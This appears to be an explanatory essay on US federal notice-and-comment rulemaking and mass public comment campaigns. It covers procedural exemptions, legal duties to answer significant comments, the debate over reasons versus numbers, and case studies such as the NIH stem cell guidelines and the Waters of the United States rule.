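# Mass public comments and their effect on rules for emerging technologies

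## How US agencies make rules and take public comments

Congress writes US laws, but federal agencies write most of the detailed rules that put those laws into effect, and these rules are also binding. Agencies publish over 2,000 final rules a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Before making a rule final, an agency must usually publish a draft, let anyone send written comments, and consider those comments. This procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Most drafts get little public attention, but a few draw thousands or even millions of comments, almost always because an organisation has asked its supporters to write. Some of these campaigns defend a draft, and others try to have it dropped or rewritten. Their chances of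 success depend partly on what the procedure requires an agency to do.

### One rule from proposal to courtroom

In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened the national limit on fine soot in outdoor air. The Clean Air Act has its own version of the usual rulemaking procedure for such standards, with the same main steps.

An agency starts by publishing a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice states the rule's legal authority, its terms or at least the subjects it will cover, and how to take part. The agency also opens a docket, the public file that holds the proposal, supporting documents and comments, usually on regulations.gov. The 1946 Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, which usually lasts 30 to 60 days. *Eliminating Public Comments*, an advocacy article by Stade, reports that EPA received nearly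 700,000 comments on soot.

When the agency publishes the final rule, it must explain its choices and answer the significant comments. The courts have had to work out which comments count as significant. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. For major rules, the roughly 4 per cent with the largest economic effects, the wait is 60 days.

Opponents can then sue. Some states and industry groups challenged the soot standard in court, arguing that EPA lacked the authority to change it. EPA defended the rule through oral argument in December 2024. After the administration changed, EPA told the court in November 2025 that the rule was unlawful and asked the judges to strike it down. Repealing a rule ordinarily takes the same steps as making one. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) points out that if the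 judges agree, EPA will be rid of the standard without taking any of those steps. The case was still pending in August 2026.

The White House and Congress can also step in. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, checks important draft rules against the law and the president's priorities before publication. For rules with large economic effects, the agency must give OIRA an assessment of costs, benefits and alternatives. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and simple majorities in both houses can pass a resolution cancelling it, which then goes to the president. Congress cancelled one rule this way before 2017, 16 in 2017 and three in 2021. In 2025 it also cancelled some decisions that were years old and some that both GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian had judged to be outside the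 act's scope. A rule that attracted a large comment campaign can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to anything in the docket.

### Which actions need comments first

An agency can issue a proposed rule or use another form of action, and its choice determines whether the public can comment beforehand.

| Action | Effect | Comments before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | None until the agency issues a final rule | Yes |
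| Interim final rule | Binding, usually at once | No; the agency invites them afterwards |
| Direct final rule | Binding from a set date unless someone objects | Yes, but only to find out whether anyone objects |
| Request for information | None; the agency is gathering views | Comments are the whole purpose, but the agency owes no reply |
| Policy statement | Explains how the agency means to use its powers | Not required |
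| Order to one company | Binds that company | No public comment required |

An interim final rule is already in force when the public comments on it. GAO found that agencies invited comments on 99 per cent of the major interim final rules they issued between January 2013 and January 2025, but agencies may not respond to the comments they receive. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a study in which about 60 per cent of interim final rules since the early 1990s never received a final version. Even a large number of comments may come too late. In February 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality used an interim final rule to remove the government-wide regulations on environmental reviews. The council received more than 108,000 comments, but four departments cut back or rewrote their own review procedures before it had answered them. It made the removal final in January 2026.

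A direct final rule works almost the opposite way, because the agency promises to withdraw it if it receives adverse comments. The Department of Energy did this on 9 July 2026, withdrawing a rule that would have put expiry dates on 21 parts of its regulations, as the National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* reports. But the department had published an almost identical proposed rule on the same day as the direct final rule, so the objectors won only an ordinary rulemaking.

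An order to one company usually has no docket where the public can comment. One example is the Commerce Department's "is-informed" letters, which tell a single firm that a particular export now needs a licence. Even for rules, the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, does not require an agency to publish a general notice if it names the persons bound and notifies them directly.

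The Act also does not require agencies to take comments on rules about their own management and personnel, or about public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. Interpretive rules and rules of agency procedure are exempt too, as are rules involving "a military or foreign affairs function". Agencies have invoked this last exemption for export controls. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, has urged agencies to take comments on military and foreign affairs rules anyway, where appropriate.

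For major rules, agencies use the good cause exemption most. It lets an agency skip the proposal if the agency finds that comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and gives its reasons. GAO reports that agencies call comment impracticable when a deadline is close, contrary to the public interest in an emergency, and unnecessary for technical corrections or when a statute already dictates the rule's content. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 major interim final rules that GAO examined. Courts have generally read the exemption narrowly, as something close to an emergency power.

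### Mass comment campaigns and the four outcomes

A mass comment campaign is an organised effort that produces many identical or similar comments on one proposal. Typically, an advocacy group's experts draft a template, and supporters send it under their own names, with or without edits. Skerry's *No Comment* describes the method from the perspective of Public Citizen, a consumer group that runs such campaigns. A substantive comment gives evidence, makes a legal argument or proposes a specific change to the text. The group behind a campaign often files a substantive comment too, in the form of a long letter from its staff or lawyers that the form letters support. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of comments from that of the argument.

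The best count of campaigns comes from the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord's *Iterative Hand-Coding and Computational Text Analysis* (2024). Judge-Lord removed from each comment any ten-word phrase that also appeared in the proposed rule, since people quote what they object to, and then looked for comments that shared a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others. Between 2005 and 2020, 60 agencies posted 42,426 dockets for comment on regulations.gov. Campaigns targeted 816 of them, a little under 2 per cent, but those 816 received 57.8 million comments, or 99.07 per cent of the total. The other dockets averaged about 13 comments each.

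Just 100 organisations mobilised more than 80 per cent of all comments. Campaigns therefore targeted the rules those organisations cared about, which are unlikely to resemble the other 98 per cent of rules. A simple comparison of rules with and without campaigns would mostly compare controversial rules with routine ones.

A proposal that draws a comment campaign can have four outcomes. The agency may formally withdraw it. It may issue a final rule, which counts as changed if it differs in substance from the proposal and unchanged if it does not. Or it may delay the decision or the date the rule takes effect.

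Comparing the wording of a proposed rule and its final version is not enough to tell whether the rule changed in substance. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) gives the example of a Federal Communications Commission rule on attaching cables to utility poles. One provision kept almost the same wording but applied to any "new attacher", a wider class than the cable operators and telecoms carriers in the proposal. A campaign can also succeed when a rule stays unchanged, because commenters sometimes support the draft. Judge-Lord found that most commenters supported the drafts they wrote about under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump.

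Even a clear change to a rule after a comment campaign is weak evidence that the campaign caused it. Stade presents the 2024 soot standard as a success for public comment, but EPA also had advice from its scientific advisory committee. Stade also compares the new standard with the old one rather than with EPA's proposal, so the comparison cannot show whether the comments changed EPA's position. A change may equally come from OIRA, a court ruling in another case, or meetings with industry held before the proposal was public. The agency may also have proposed more than it wanted, expecting to give some of it up. Judge-Lord scores a group's success by how closely the changes between the draft and final rule match what the group asked for. This is the standard method for data of this kind, but it does not prove that the group influenced the rule.

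EPA's handling of coke ovens, which make fuel for steel mills, shows how easily an observer could misjudge the effect of objections. In July 2025 the agency postponed emission standards for the ovens without first taking public comment, calling the deadlines infeasible. In October it reversed the postponement, saying firms faced no significant immediate difficulty, and an observer might well have credited the objectors. But in November the president exempted all coke ovens from the standards for two years, calling the timetable impossible.

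Better evidence of a campaign's effect comes from similar rules that drew no campaign, and from the agency's own account of why it changed course. That account may overstate the comments' influence, since officials who expect a lawsuit have good reason to present their decision as a response to the comments. A comment can also matter without changing the final rule, because it goes into the record, where a later challenger can use it in court.

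### Limits on commenting since 2025

The second Trump administration has relied on broader grounds than its predecessors to issue rules without first taking public comments, and it has made comments harder to submit in bulk.

*Access Denied* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, examined 591 final rules that six departments and agencies issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. The agencies bypassed the ordinary procedure for 182 of them, or 31 per cent. For more than half of those 182 rules they took no comments, even afterwards, and for a quarter they gave no reason.

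The Union of Concerned Scientists did not compare its 31 per cent figure with earlier administrations, and the figure includes interim final rules, direct final rules and postponed start dates, all of which earlier presidents used. As a partial baseline, GAO found that 128 of 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, about 11 per cent, were interim or direct final rules with no prior proposal. But GAO looked only at major rules and the Union of Concerned Scientists looked at rules of every size, so the gap between 11 and 31 per cent does not measure the change. Many expedited rules are also minor. The Yale Journal on Regulation counted 70 in July 2026, a month with 287 final rules, and 47 of the 70 were temporary rules that imposed almost no duties. The most burdensome, with 194 separate obligations, was an interim final rule on the powers of state and local police against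 drones.

The government's reasons for skipping public comment are partly legal. Starting in February 2025, the White House and OIRA told agencies to look for regulations that ten recent Supreme Court decisions had made unlawful and to repeal them without comment, on the theory that comment on an unlawful rule is unnecessary. Hart-Curran and Kranz object that agencies, rather than courts, would be deciding that the rules are unlawful, and that agencies would often still have a choice about what to do next, which comments could inform. Few agencies have relied on the theory so far.

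Other reasons are practical. The Department of Health and Human Services had taken comments since 1971 on grant and benefit rules that were exempt from the requirement, but stopped in March 2025, arguing that the extra procedure was costly and kept it from adapting quickly. The Small Business Administration ended a similar policy on 31 August 2026 in favour of "acting more nimbly", and put the saving at $32,340 a year, according to Mondaq's *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice And Comment Procedures*. Yale E360's *Trump has largely deprived the US public of a voice* (2026) concedes that the present system is slow and frustrates presidents of both parties, but argues that rules made without early comment will contain more errors and be easier to overturn.

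Courts have differed on when agencies can skip public comment. In 2026 a federal district court in Washington struck down parts of a rule on immigration appeals that the Justice Department had issued without prior comment. The department had relied partly on the foreign affairs exemption, but the court said this argument would cover essentially any immigration rule. The government has appealed. In July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a challenge to an interim final rule on steel plants because EPA had since taken comments and issued a final version. An agency can therefore keep an immediate rule in force for months without ever having to defend its decision to skip prior comment. Brill (2026) reports in *DOL Prevails Over AFL-CIO's Union Disclosure Rule Challenge* that in November another Washington judge let the Labor Department finalise a six-year-old proposal without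 a new comment period.

Agencies are still proposing rules. According to Leahey (2026), in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, they published 126 proposed rules in October 2024 and 139 in October 2026, when 694 comment periods also closed.

A technical change affected mass campaigns more directly. In 2021 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs regulations.gov, opened an interface that let outside software post comments straight to a docket. GSA said at the launch that the interface would help advocacy and membership groups submit large volumes of comments. Groups had to pass an identity check and certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the comments came from real people. On 8 August 2025 GSA closed the interface to everyone except approved federal users. In an email to the groups, quoted in 404 Media's *The Government Just Made it Harder for The Public to Comment*, GSA apologised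 for the lack of warning but gave no reason. More than 120 organisations asked GSA to restore access.

The interface was still closed to outside systems in February 2026, when the campaign software company Bonterra (2026) told its customers about a replacement process. Supporters now copy a prepared text, follow a link to regulations.gov, and paste and submit the text themselves. In August 2026, GSA's page for developers still described the interface and mentioned neither its closure nor a reopening. Anyone can still comment through the website, and often by post or email. The change adds work for supporters who could once comment by clicking a button, but not for a trade association's lawyer who uploads a long letter.

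## The view that agencies respond to reasons, not numbers

Many administrative lawyers think an agency changes a rule when a comment contains a fact or an argument that the agency cannot answer, and that it matters little how many people sent it. A form letter and a trade association's legal brief go into the same docket, but the agency has different duties towards them, and these lawyers think this difference explains most of what comments achieve. Rulemaking is "not about casting votes, but about contributing input", the administrative lawyer Bill Funk wrote in the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Public Needs a Voice in Policy*. His example was a rulemaking on texting while driving, in which one person had written little more than that texting "should definitely be banned". Participants in a discussion in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Role of Technology in Public Participation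 in the Regulatory Process* (2024) explained that agencies must justify their rules from the evidence in the record, and a bare preference adds nothing to that evidence.

### The duty to answer significant comments

The Administrative Procedure Act requires only that an agency consider the relevant material and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The duty to answer significant comments comes from court rulings, especially those of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

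In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that a chance to comment is meaningless unless the agency responds to the significant points. It treated a comment as significant if it would, if true, raise a point relevant to the agency's decision and, if adopted, require a change in the proposed rule. A comment consisting only of "Drop this rule" fails the first part of this test because it makes no claim that the agency could check.

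Later cases limited the duty, so an agency need not answer every comment or analyse every alternative that someone mentions. The D.C. Circuit's *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), a case about stem cell research, restates the rule that failing to answer a comment matters only if it shows that the agency did not consider the relevant factors. A lawsuit over an ignored comment therefore challenges the quality of the agency's reasoning. The Supreme Court's main precedent on that subject is *State Farm* (1983), a case about airbags in cars. It allows a court to strike down a rule if the agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

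None of these tests depends on the number of commenters. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1987 decision on water pollution permits, the D.C. Circuit rejected the idea that the side with more commenters should prevail.

Lawyers who want to stop rules give the same advice. Governing for Impact's *Writing Adverse Comments* (2025), a guide for opponents of the Trump administration's deregulation, explains that agencies must respond to each distinct argument rather than each comment, and need not give an argument more weight because many people repeat it. It concludes that form letters generally have no bearing on later litigation. The group would benefit from any tactic that worked in court, so its low opinion of form letters is some evidence that they don't help there.

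One comment can also help people who never wrote one. Courts generally refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, but a challenger can use an objection that someone else raised. An agency that reverses a policy must give a fuller explanation if people have seriously relied on the old one, so a commenter can make the reversal harder to justify by documenting who relied on the policy and how.

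### An invented docket

Suppose a transport agency proposes that all 50,000 delivery robots on the country's pavements carry a radio beacon. It expects the beacons to cost $40 each per year, or $2 million in total, and to prevent collisions that would cost $3 million. It receives 12,502 comments.

| Number | Content | What the agency owes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 identical letters | Companies could use the beacons to track customers | One answer about tracking |
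| 2,000 short messages | "I oppose this rule" | No specific answer |
| 500 letters | Ban delivery robots altogether | Probably nothing, since the agency proposed no ban |
| 1 letter from a small manufacturer | Supplier quotes put the beacon at $90 a year | An answer about costs |
| 1 letter from a hospital engineer | In tests, the beacon disrupted insulin pumps | An answer about safety |

The agency can answer the 10,000 letters in one paragraph, perhaps by explaining that the beacon transmits only a serial number, and it would need the same paragraph to answer ten.

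The manufacturer's quotes are harder to deal with. At $90 each, the beacons would cost $4.5 million a year, which is $1.5 million more than the benefits. The agency could show that the quotes are unusual, specify a cheaper beacon, or point to benefits it had not priced. But if it keeps the $40 figure without explanation, a robot company that sues can show the judges where the reasoning fails. Courts review such calculations deferentially, but Governing for Impact cites a 2023 ruling that a serious flaw in one can be reason enough to strike down a rule.

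The two expert letters may succeed without a lawsuit. Answering them takes staff time, and an agency may drop a disputed provision if it cannot prepare a legally adequate reply by its target date. The organisers of the 10,000 letters could have had the same effect by asking their supporters for evidence, such as reports of beacons interfering with medical devices.

### How two Supreme Court rulings in 2024 raised the stakes

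In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a federal plan to cut ozone-forming pollution that drifts between states. EPA had designed the plan for 23 states together, and commenters had questioned whether it would still make sense if some states dropped out. The Court voted five to four to pause enforcement because it thought EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned response. Legal scholar Daniel Deacon, quoted by Governing for Impact, thought the majority read the objectors' comments very generously while demanding more clarity from the government. If lower courts do the same, an agency could have to reply in detail to even a loosely worded objection, though sending more copies of that objection would not give it more weight.

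*Loper Bright* (2024) ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, so a comment arguing that Congress never authorised a rule poses a greater legal risk to the agency. The Court added that an agency's long-standing interpretation may still deserve great weight, particularly if it dates from the law's passage, which gives commenters reason to document any departure from past practice. Rules on new technologies look especially vulnerable because agencies often have to apply old laws to things the drafters had never seen.

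### The case for discounting numbers

The law allows agencies to ignore the size of a campaign, and *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2013) makes a full case that they should. Farina, Newhart and Heidt all worked on Regulation Room, a Cornell University website that helped members of the public comment on real proposals, so they were not opposed to public participation.

Their argument starts by distinguishing four kinds of preference by how people form them. Spontaneous preferences have little thought or information behind them. "Group-framed" preferences are positions people adopt because of what a trusted organisation has told them. Informed preferences come after considering reasonably full facts and the arguments on both sides, and adaptive preferences also take account of what is workable, given the law and other people's claims. Elections count all four equally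 because voters do not have to explain themselves, but a rule is only as good as the reasons behind it. "Participation that counts requires reason-giving," they write, and form letters mostly express group-framed preferences.

Such letters are also a poor guide to public opinion. An advocacy group's supporters are not a representative sample, and some of them write repeatedly. The political scientist Stuart Shulman found that over half the emails on two proposals, about mercury pollution and polar bears, came from people who had sent at least two form comments. Some had sent more than 300. People might also change their minds if they knew more. Farina and colleagues cite an experiment in which a majority favoured cutting US foreign aid until they learned what share of the budget it took. A majority then favoured increasing it. A court would overturn an agency's decision if officials had reached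 it on incomplete facts and without considering the other side. Farina and colleagues see no reason for officials to defer to comments with the same defects.

The main objection comes from the law professor Nina Mendelson. Many regulatory decisions turn on values as well as facts, such as how much a wild species is worth to people who will never see it, and a citizen's view on those questions seems relevant even without data. Mendelson (2011), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, found that agencies typically concentrate on technical comments and largely dismiss comments about values, even when they arrive in large numbers. Her finding supports the claim that agencies respond to reasons, but it raises the question of whether they define reasons too narrowly. Farina and colleagues answer that choices between values need deliberation too. They accept that their standard puts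 most individuals and small groups at a disadvantage, since unlike companies and trade associations, they cannot afford the lawyers and analysts who write useful comments.

### The 2009 stem cell guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, put the view into practice in 2009. Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of human cell, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. In 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to about 60 existing cell lines (populations of cells grown from a single source). On 9 March 2009 President Obama lifted the limit by executive order and told NIH to write new guidelines. NIH's draft, published on 23 April, allowed funding for research on cells from embryos that fertility patients no longer needed and had agreed to donate.

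NIH had received about 49,000 comments when the comment period closed on 26 May, according to the final guidelines in the Federal Register (2009). The Archdiocese of Baltimore's *NIH rejects comments opposing funding of embryonic stem-cell research* reports that about 30,000 of them opposed any federal funding of embryonic stem-cell research. If the comments had been votes, the guidelines would have lost by about three to two. The US Catholic bishops' conference and an affiliated group had directed 9,436 comments to NIH.

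NIH set the 30,000 comments aside. Its acting director, Raynard Kington, told reporters that NIH had asked only how to fund the research, not whether to fund it. Richard Doerflinger of the bishops' conference called this disingenuous, since those commenters were telling NIH to start again.

Technical comments fared better. The draft would have applied detailed rules about consent forms to embryos donated years earlier, which threatened to exclude cell lines created under the ethical standards of the time. The final version let a working group review older lines case by case. NIH also agreed to set up a registry of approved lines so that each applicant would not have to prove eligibility again. It corrected its scientific definition of the cells and required that donors know how long they could withdraw consent. In *NIH human embryonic stem cell guidelines responsive to comments* (2009), CIRM,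 California's stem cell funding agency, welcomed the changes and noted that they matched its own recommendations.

NIH refused researchers' requests to approve all the older lines automatically and to fund work on cells from embryos created for research. It explained the second refusal partly by the lack of a public consensus. So NIH gave weight to public opinion, but it judged that opinion from years of debate in Congress and elsewhere, not from the 49,000 comments.

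Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued. They argued mainly that the guidelines broke a law against funding research in which embryos are destroyed. They won a temporary ban on the funding in 2010, but the appeals court lifted it in 2011, relying on the deference to agencies that *Loper Bright* has since ended. They also complained that NIH had never answered their comments.

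The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2011) rejected that complaint for two reasons. NIH's notice had not invited comments on whether to fund the research, and the president's order had already settled that question, so guidelines that banned funding would have been unlawful. The D.C. Circuit agreed in August 2012, relying on the order. It reasoned that NIH had to carry out the president's policy as far as the law allowed, and that comments calling for an end to all funding had no bearing on how to do that. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

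Judge Janice Rogers Brown accepted the result but worried that the majority had set no clear limit on an agency's freedom to ignore comments that contradict a president's goals. In Notice & Comment's *Sherley You're Joking*, the law professor Nicholas Bagley imagined President Reagan ordering officials to withdraw the airbag rule in *State Farm*. Under the reasoning in *Sherley*, those officials could have ignored every objection. Bagley thought NIH should have won on a simpler ground, the Act's exemption for rules about grants.

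The case is good evidence that numbers alone do not sway an agency, but weaker evidence that reasons do. Sherley and Deisher were experts, and the unanswered comments cited scientific problems as well as ethical ones. The scientists who got changes wanted the research to go ahead, as the president did. NIH seems to have sorted the comments first by whether the commenters accepted the president's decision, and only then by the quality of their arguments.

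### What the view predicts

If this view is right, a short comment with a new fact or a strong legal argument should change a rule more often than a large campaign without either. A campaign should matter only when its members tell officials something they did not know, as security researchers did about a 2015 proposal on exports of hacking software. Form letters should make no difference once expert comments are taken into account, a prediction that statistical studies can test.

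Some early evidence supports this view. Farina and colleagues describe a study by the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who scored comments on three regulations for their sophistication. The score predicted whether the agency adopted a suggestion, while the commenter's identity did not, but three regulations is a very small sample. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 rules from four agencies and still found a bias towards business after controlling for signs of quality such as length and attached documents. The Yackees acknowledge that these measures are crude, so the bias may partly reflect better arguments from businesses that the measures missed.

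Generative AI may make the distinction between form letters and substantive comments less clear. Participants in the GW Regulatory Studies Center discussion expected it to help people turn an opinion into a useful account of their own experience. They also feared that agencies would receive large numbers of comments that differ just enough to get past their software for detecting duplicates. An agency would still have to answer each argument only once, but finding the arguments would take more work.

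All these predictions concern the career officials who draft rules and answer comments. Political appointees must approve the result, and Farina and colleagues think it implausible that appointees ignore a large campaign. They even consider it proper for appointees to weigh mass comments by the political pressure behind them.

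## The view that numbers work through political pressure

On a second view, large numbers of comments matter because they give officials and politicians information about the politics of a rule. Political appointees can use this information because they answer to the White House and have to deal with Congress. The law professor Michael Herz (2021), in *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs*, asks what duplicate comments can add if agencies read comments instead of counting them. Judge-Lord's answer is "political information". Judge-Lord and the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter study how campaigns might affect agencies in practice, while Mendelson and Cuéllar mainly argue that agencies should take more notice of what ordinary people want.

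### What officials can learn from form letters

Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* distinguishes political information from technical information such as data and legal arguments. Officials can learn from a campaign how many people care about a proposal, how strongly they feel and how far the conflict could spread. People who already care are easier to mobilise, so a huge response to a modest effort suggests that supporters feel strongly.

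Officials often have no better source than mass comments for judging public support. Pollsters rarely ask about the issues that come up in rulemaking, and lobby groups can exaggerate their following. In *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord gives the example of the Poker Players Alliance, which claimed more than 840,000 members when it commented on internet gambling rules. Many had joined by signing up for a free online game. A group that gets its supporters to write about a particular rule offers better evidence that they exist and agree with the group.

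Judge-Lord counts a coalition's form letters and its lawyers' brief as one effort. *Lost in the Flood?*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, compared how EPA treated form letters with how it treated substantive comments, and the form letters did worse. Judge-Lord objects that this treats the Sierra Club's digital team and its lawyers as competitors. The lawyers ask for specific changes and the digital team shows that people want them, so a fairer test would compare the lawyers' results with and without a campaign. Counting by coalition also changes the number of successes, because 40 allied groups that ask for the same change and get it have one success together. Balla and colleagues counted 1,049 campaigns on 22 rules, nearly 50 per rule, but Judge-Lord finds that an EPA rule rarely draws campaigns from more than two or three coalitions.

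### The direct path: changing officials' minds

On the direct path, a coalition files its brief and its supporters send letters. Officials see how much support the brief has, reconsider whose interests the rule should serve, and revise the rule.

In *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, Garbow and McDermott (2014), who were both senior lawyers at EPA, describe something close to this view. They compare sending a form letter to clicking "agree" on an advocacy group's analysis. The click doesn't make the analysis more accurate, but EPA can learn from it how widely people value the analysis. A large number of comments can be "a wake-up call" when officials had expected interest from only a few specialists. They reject majority voting, but point out that the Administrative Procedure Act lets people submit "data, views, or arguments", so a view alone is a legitimate comment.

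Judge-Lord makes the idea more precise by adapting a mathematical model by Brian Libgober. In Libgober's model, an official chooses the rule that produces the most satisfaction in total, after giving each group's satisfaction a weight that reflects how much the official cares about that group. Libgober treats the weights as fixed. Judge-Lord splits each one into three parts:

weight = fixed taste + direct shift + strategic shift

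In a direct shift, the agency changes its mind about what a group deserves, while in a strategic shift it responds to new political circumstances, such as a letter from a senator who can cut its budget.

Suppose an official choosing a pollution limit prefers 6 units, while industry wants 10 and local residents want 2. If everyone's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their preferred limit, the official's best choice is the weighted average of the three numbers. With a weight of 2 on the official's own preference and 1 on each of the others, the average is 6. If a campaign raises the residents' weight to 2, the average falls to 5.2, even though the residents have supplied no new facts about pollution.

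Agencies usually deny that political pressure from mass comments affects their decisions. In response to several comment campaigns, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a rough count might show public interest in a topic, but that it had to decide based on the facts and the law. However, an agency expecting a lawsuit would say this even if the number of comments had influenced it.

### The indirect path: pressure from Congress, the press and the White House

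The indirect path begins with the same letters. Campaigners often collect postcodes so that they can forward copies to each supporter's representatives. Legislators who had never heard of the proposal learn that their constituents care about it, and some write to the agency or question its head at a hearing. Officials then know what these legislators want and what might happen if the agency refuses, and may revise the rule to avoid a fight.

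In Brookings' *More than spam?* (2017), Potter argues that comment campaigns can draw the attention of journalists as well as lawmakers, and are a fairly cheap way to do so for advocacy groups that cannot match industry's spending. Michael Halpern, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds the White House to that audience in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (2014). He accuses its budget office, which includes OIRA, of repeatedly weakening rules that agencies had sent it. He argues that a large campaign shows political appointees that people are watching, which can protect the staff who wrote the rule.

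Political scientists have long compared interest groups to a fire alarm that alerts Congress when an agency misbehaves. Judge-Lord thinks a campaign can also attract legislators who want credit for a popular rule, or deter those who would have attacked it. The main example is the US register of people who do not want telemarketing calls. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission proposed it under President George W. Bush and feared that the industry's allies in Congress would block it. Thousands of people wrote in support, encouraged by groups such as the Consumer Federation of America. Agency officials told Judge-Lord that the volume "scared off" the opponents, and Congress wrote the commission's authority into law the following year. The account relies on what officials remembered in 2018, and legislators could probably have guessed that voters disliked telemarketers. But it describes how comments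 could affect a rule without changing anyone's mind at the agency.

Pressure through Congress can work without a mass public. When the same commission proposed rules on funerals and used cars, undertakers and car dealers were numerous and well connected in legislators' districts, and Congress forced the commission to back down.

### Why delay can be the aim

A coalition that cannot stop a rule may still gain by delaying it. When President Bush succeeded President Clinton, the trade commission's staff expected the new administration to withdraw or shelve many unfinished rules. Opponents who expect a friendlier government after the next election have good reason to ask for a longer comment period. Halpern reports that all sides use comment periods this way.

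Sending more letters is less certain to cause delay. Stuart Shapiro's 2008 study of nine rules suggested that rulemakings with mass comments might take longer, but nine rules are too few to establish a pattern. Garbow and McDermott say that staff can group and count identical letters with little effort. If campaigns do slow agencies down, the political attention they bring is a more likely cause than the work of reading the letters.

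A delay in when a rule takes effect can also be a complete victory for commenters. In 2008 EPA proposed to make states and firms measure fine particles directly instead of using larger ones as a substitute. Six state regulators asked only for more time, and EPA granted it in the final rule. Judge-Lord gives them the top score for success, although the rule went through. When commenters ask for both a delay and a change in the text, Judge-Lord scores them on the text, so the data will miss some campaigns that won the delay they wanted.

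Some organisers do not expect to affect the rule. They may want to claim credit for a decision the agency has already made, or to recruit members and donors through a campaign they expect to lose. The Sierra Club defended methane standards in 2017 with little hope of persuading the Trump administration, but people who used its comment form agreed to receive its messages. Supporters recruited during a losing campaign can help put the rule's repeal or revival on the next government's agenda.

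### When the law leaves a value choice open

Mendelson argues that numbers should matter when an agency faces a choice that its expertise cannot settle. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety" but does not specify how large that margin must be. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a pollutant will harm, but has no special authority to decide how many is acceptable. Elections give officials little guidance, because voters choose between a few candidates who each hold positions on hundreds of subjects. People who comment are at least responding to a specific proposal. Cuéllar's study of three regulations supports her argument, since it found that comments from ordinary people were less sophisticated than those from organisations but nearly always raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal task.

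Mendelson would have agencies pay special attention to comments when they are numerous, mostly agree, make a coherent case, raise something the law lets the agency consider, and point in a direction the agency had not been considering. She does not want agencies to hold a vote, and a large number of comments would not be enough by itself. About 670,000 people commented on whether to list the polar bear as a threatened species, but the law requires officials to decide that on scientific evidence, so public preferences may well have been irrelevant.

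Jet ski use at Assateague, a protected seashore, was a better case for listening. The National Park Service received about 7,600 comments, and 7,264 of them supported a complete ban. It allowed jet skis in two areas, and in its final rule it never discussed the demand for a ban. Mendelson prefers what the road safety agency did in 1997, when it was deciding who could have a switch to turn off their airbags. About 600 of the 700 comments came from the general public, and almost all of those supported giving everyone the choice. The agency believed that people were misjudging the risks, so it held focus groups to find out whether better information would help. It then restricted the switches tightly but added a public education campaign. The commenters lost on the main question, but they got the agency to investigate their concerns.

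An obvious objection is that commenters are self-selected. The law professor Stuart Benjamin has suggested that random opinion polls would be a better guide. Mendelson replies that polls also miss people who refuse to answer, and that a poll on one specific rule takes time to design. Ordinary dockets are skewed too. In the 40 rules the Yackees studied, businesses sent more than 57 per cent of the comments and public interest groups sent 6 per cent, so an agency that ignores mass campaigns is left with a sample dominated by business. Judge-Lord adds that voters and people who attend public hearings are also self-selected. Mendelson's later essay, *Should Mass Comments Count?* (2013), proposes limiting how many identical comments one person can file and making groups disclose which comment websites they sponsor.

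These replies give good reasons to reject the idea that agencies should ignore campaigns, since an agency can still learn from a biased sample about a problem it has missed. They do not show that the percentages in a docket measure public opinion, although the head of the EPA came close to using them that way in 2015.

### The Waters of the United States rule

The Clean Water Act protects "the waters of the United States", and people had fought in court for years over which streams and wetlands that phrase covers. In 2014 EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a fairly broad definition and received over a million comments, about 90 per cent of them through organised campaigns.

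A coalition of 15 environmental groups produced about 944,000 of the comments. One member, the Natural Resources Defense Council, also filed a highly technical 69-page comment for itself and several allies. The Council asked the agencies to keep the proposed protections for tributaries and neighbouring waters and to strengthen the rule in three other ways. Potter also counted 47 campaigns with more than 27,000 participants who wanted EPA to abandon the rule, including the American Farm Bureau Federation's "Ditch the Rule".

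In 2015 EPA's administrator, Gina McCarthy, told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments and that 87.1 per cent of them supported the rule. The agencies finished it soon after. They kept the protections the coalition had defended and added some for isolated waters such as prairie potholes, but did not change the exemptions for ditches and waste treatment systems. Judge-Lord scores this as 1 on a scale from -2 to 2, meaning the coalition got some of what it wanted.

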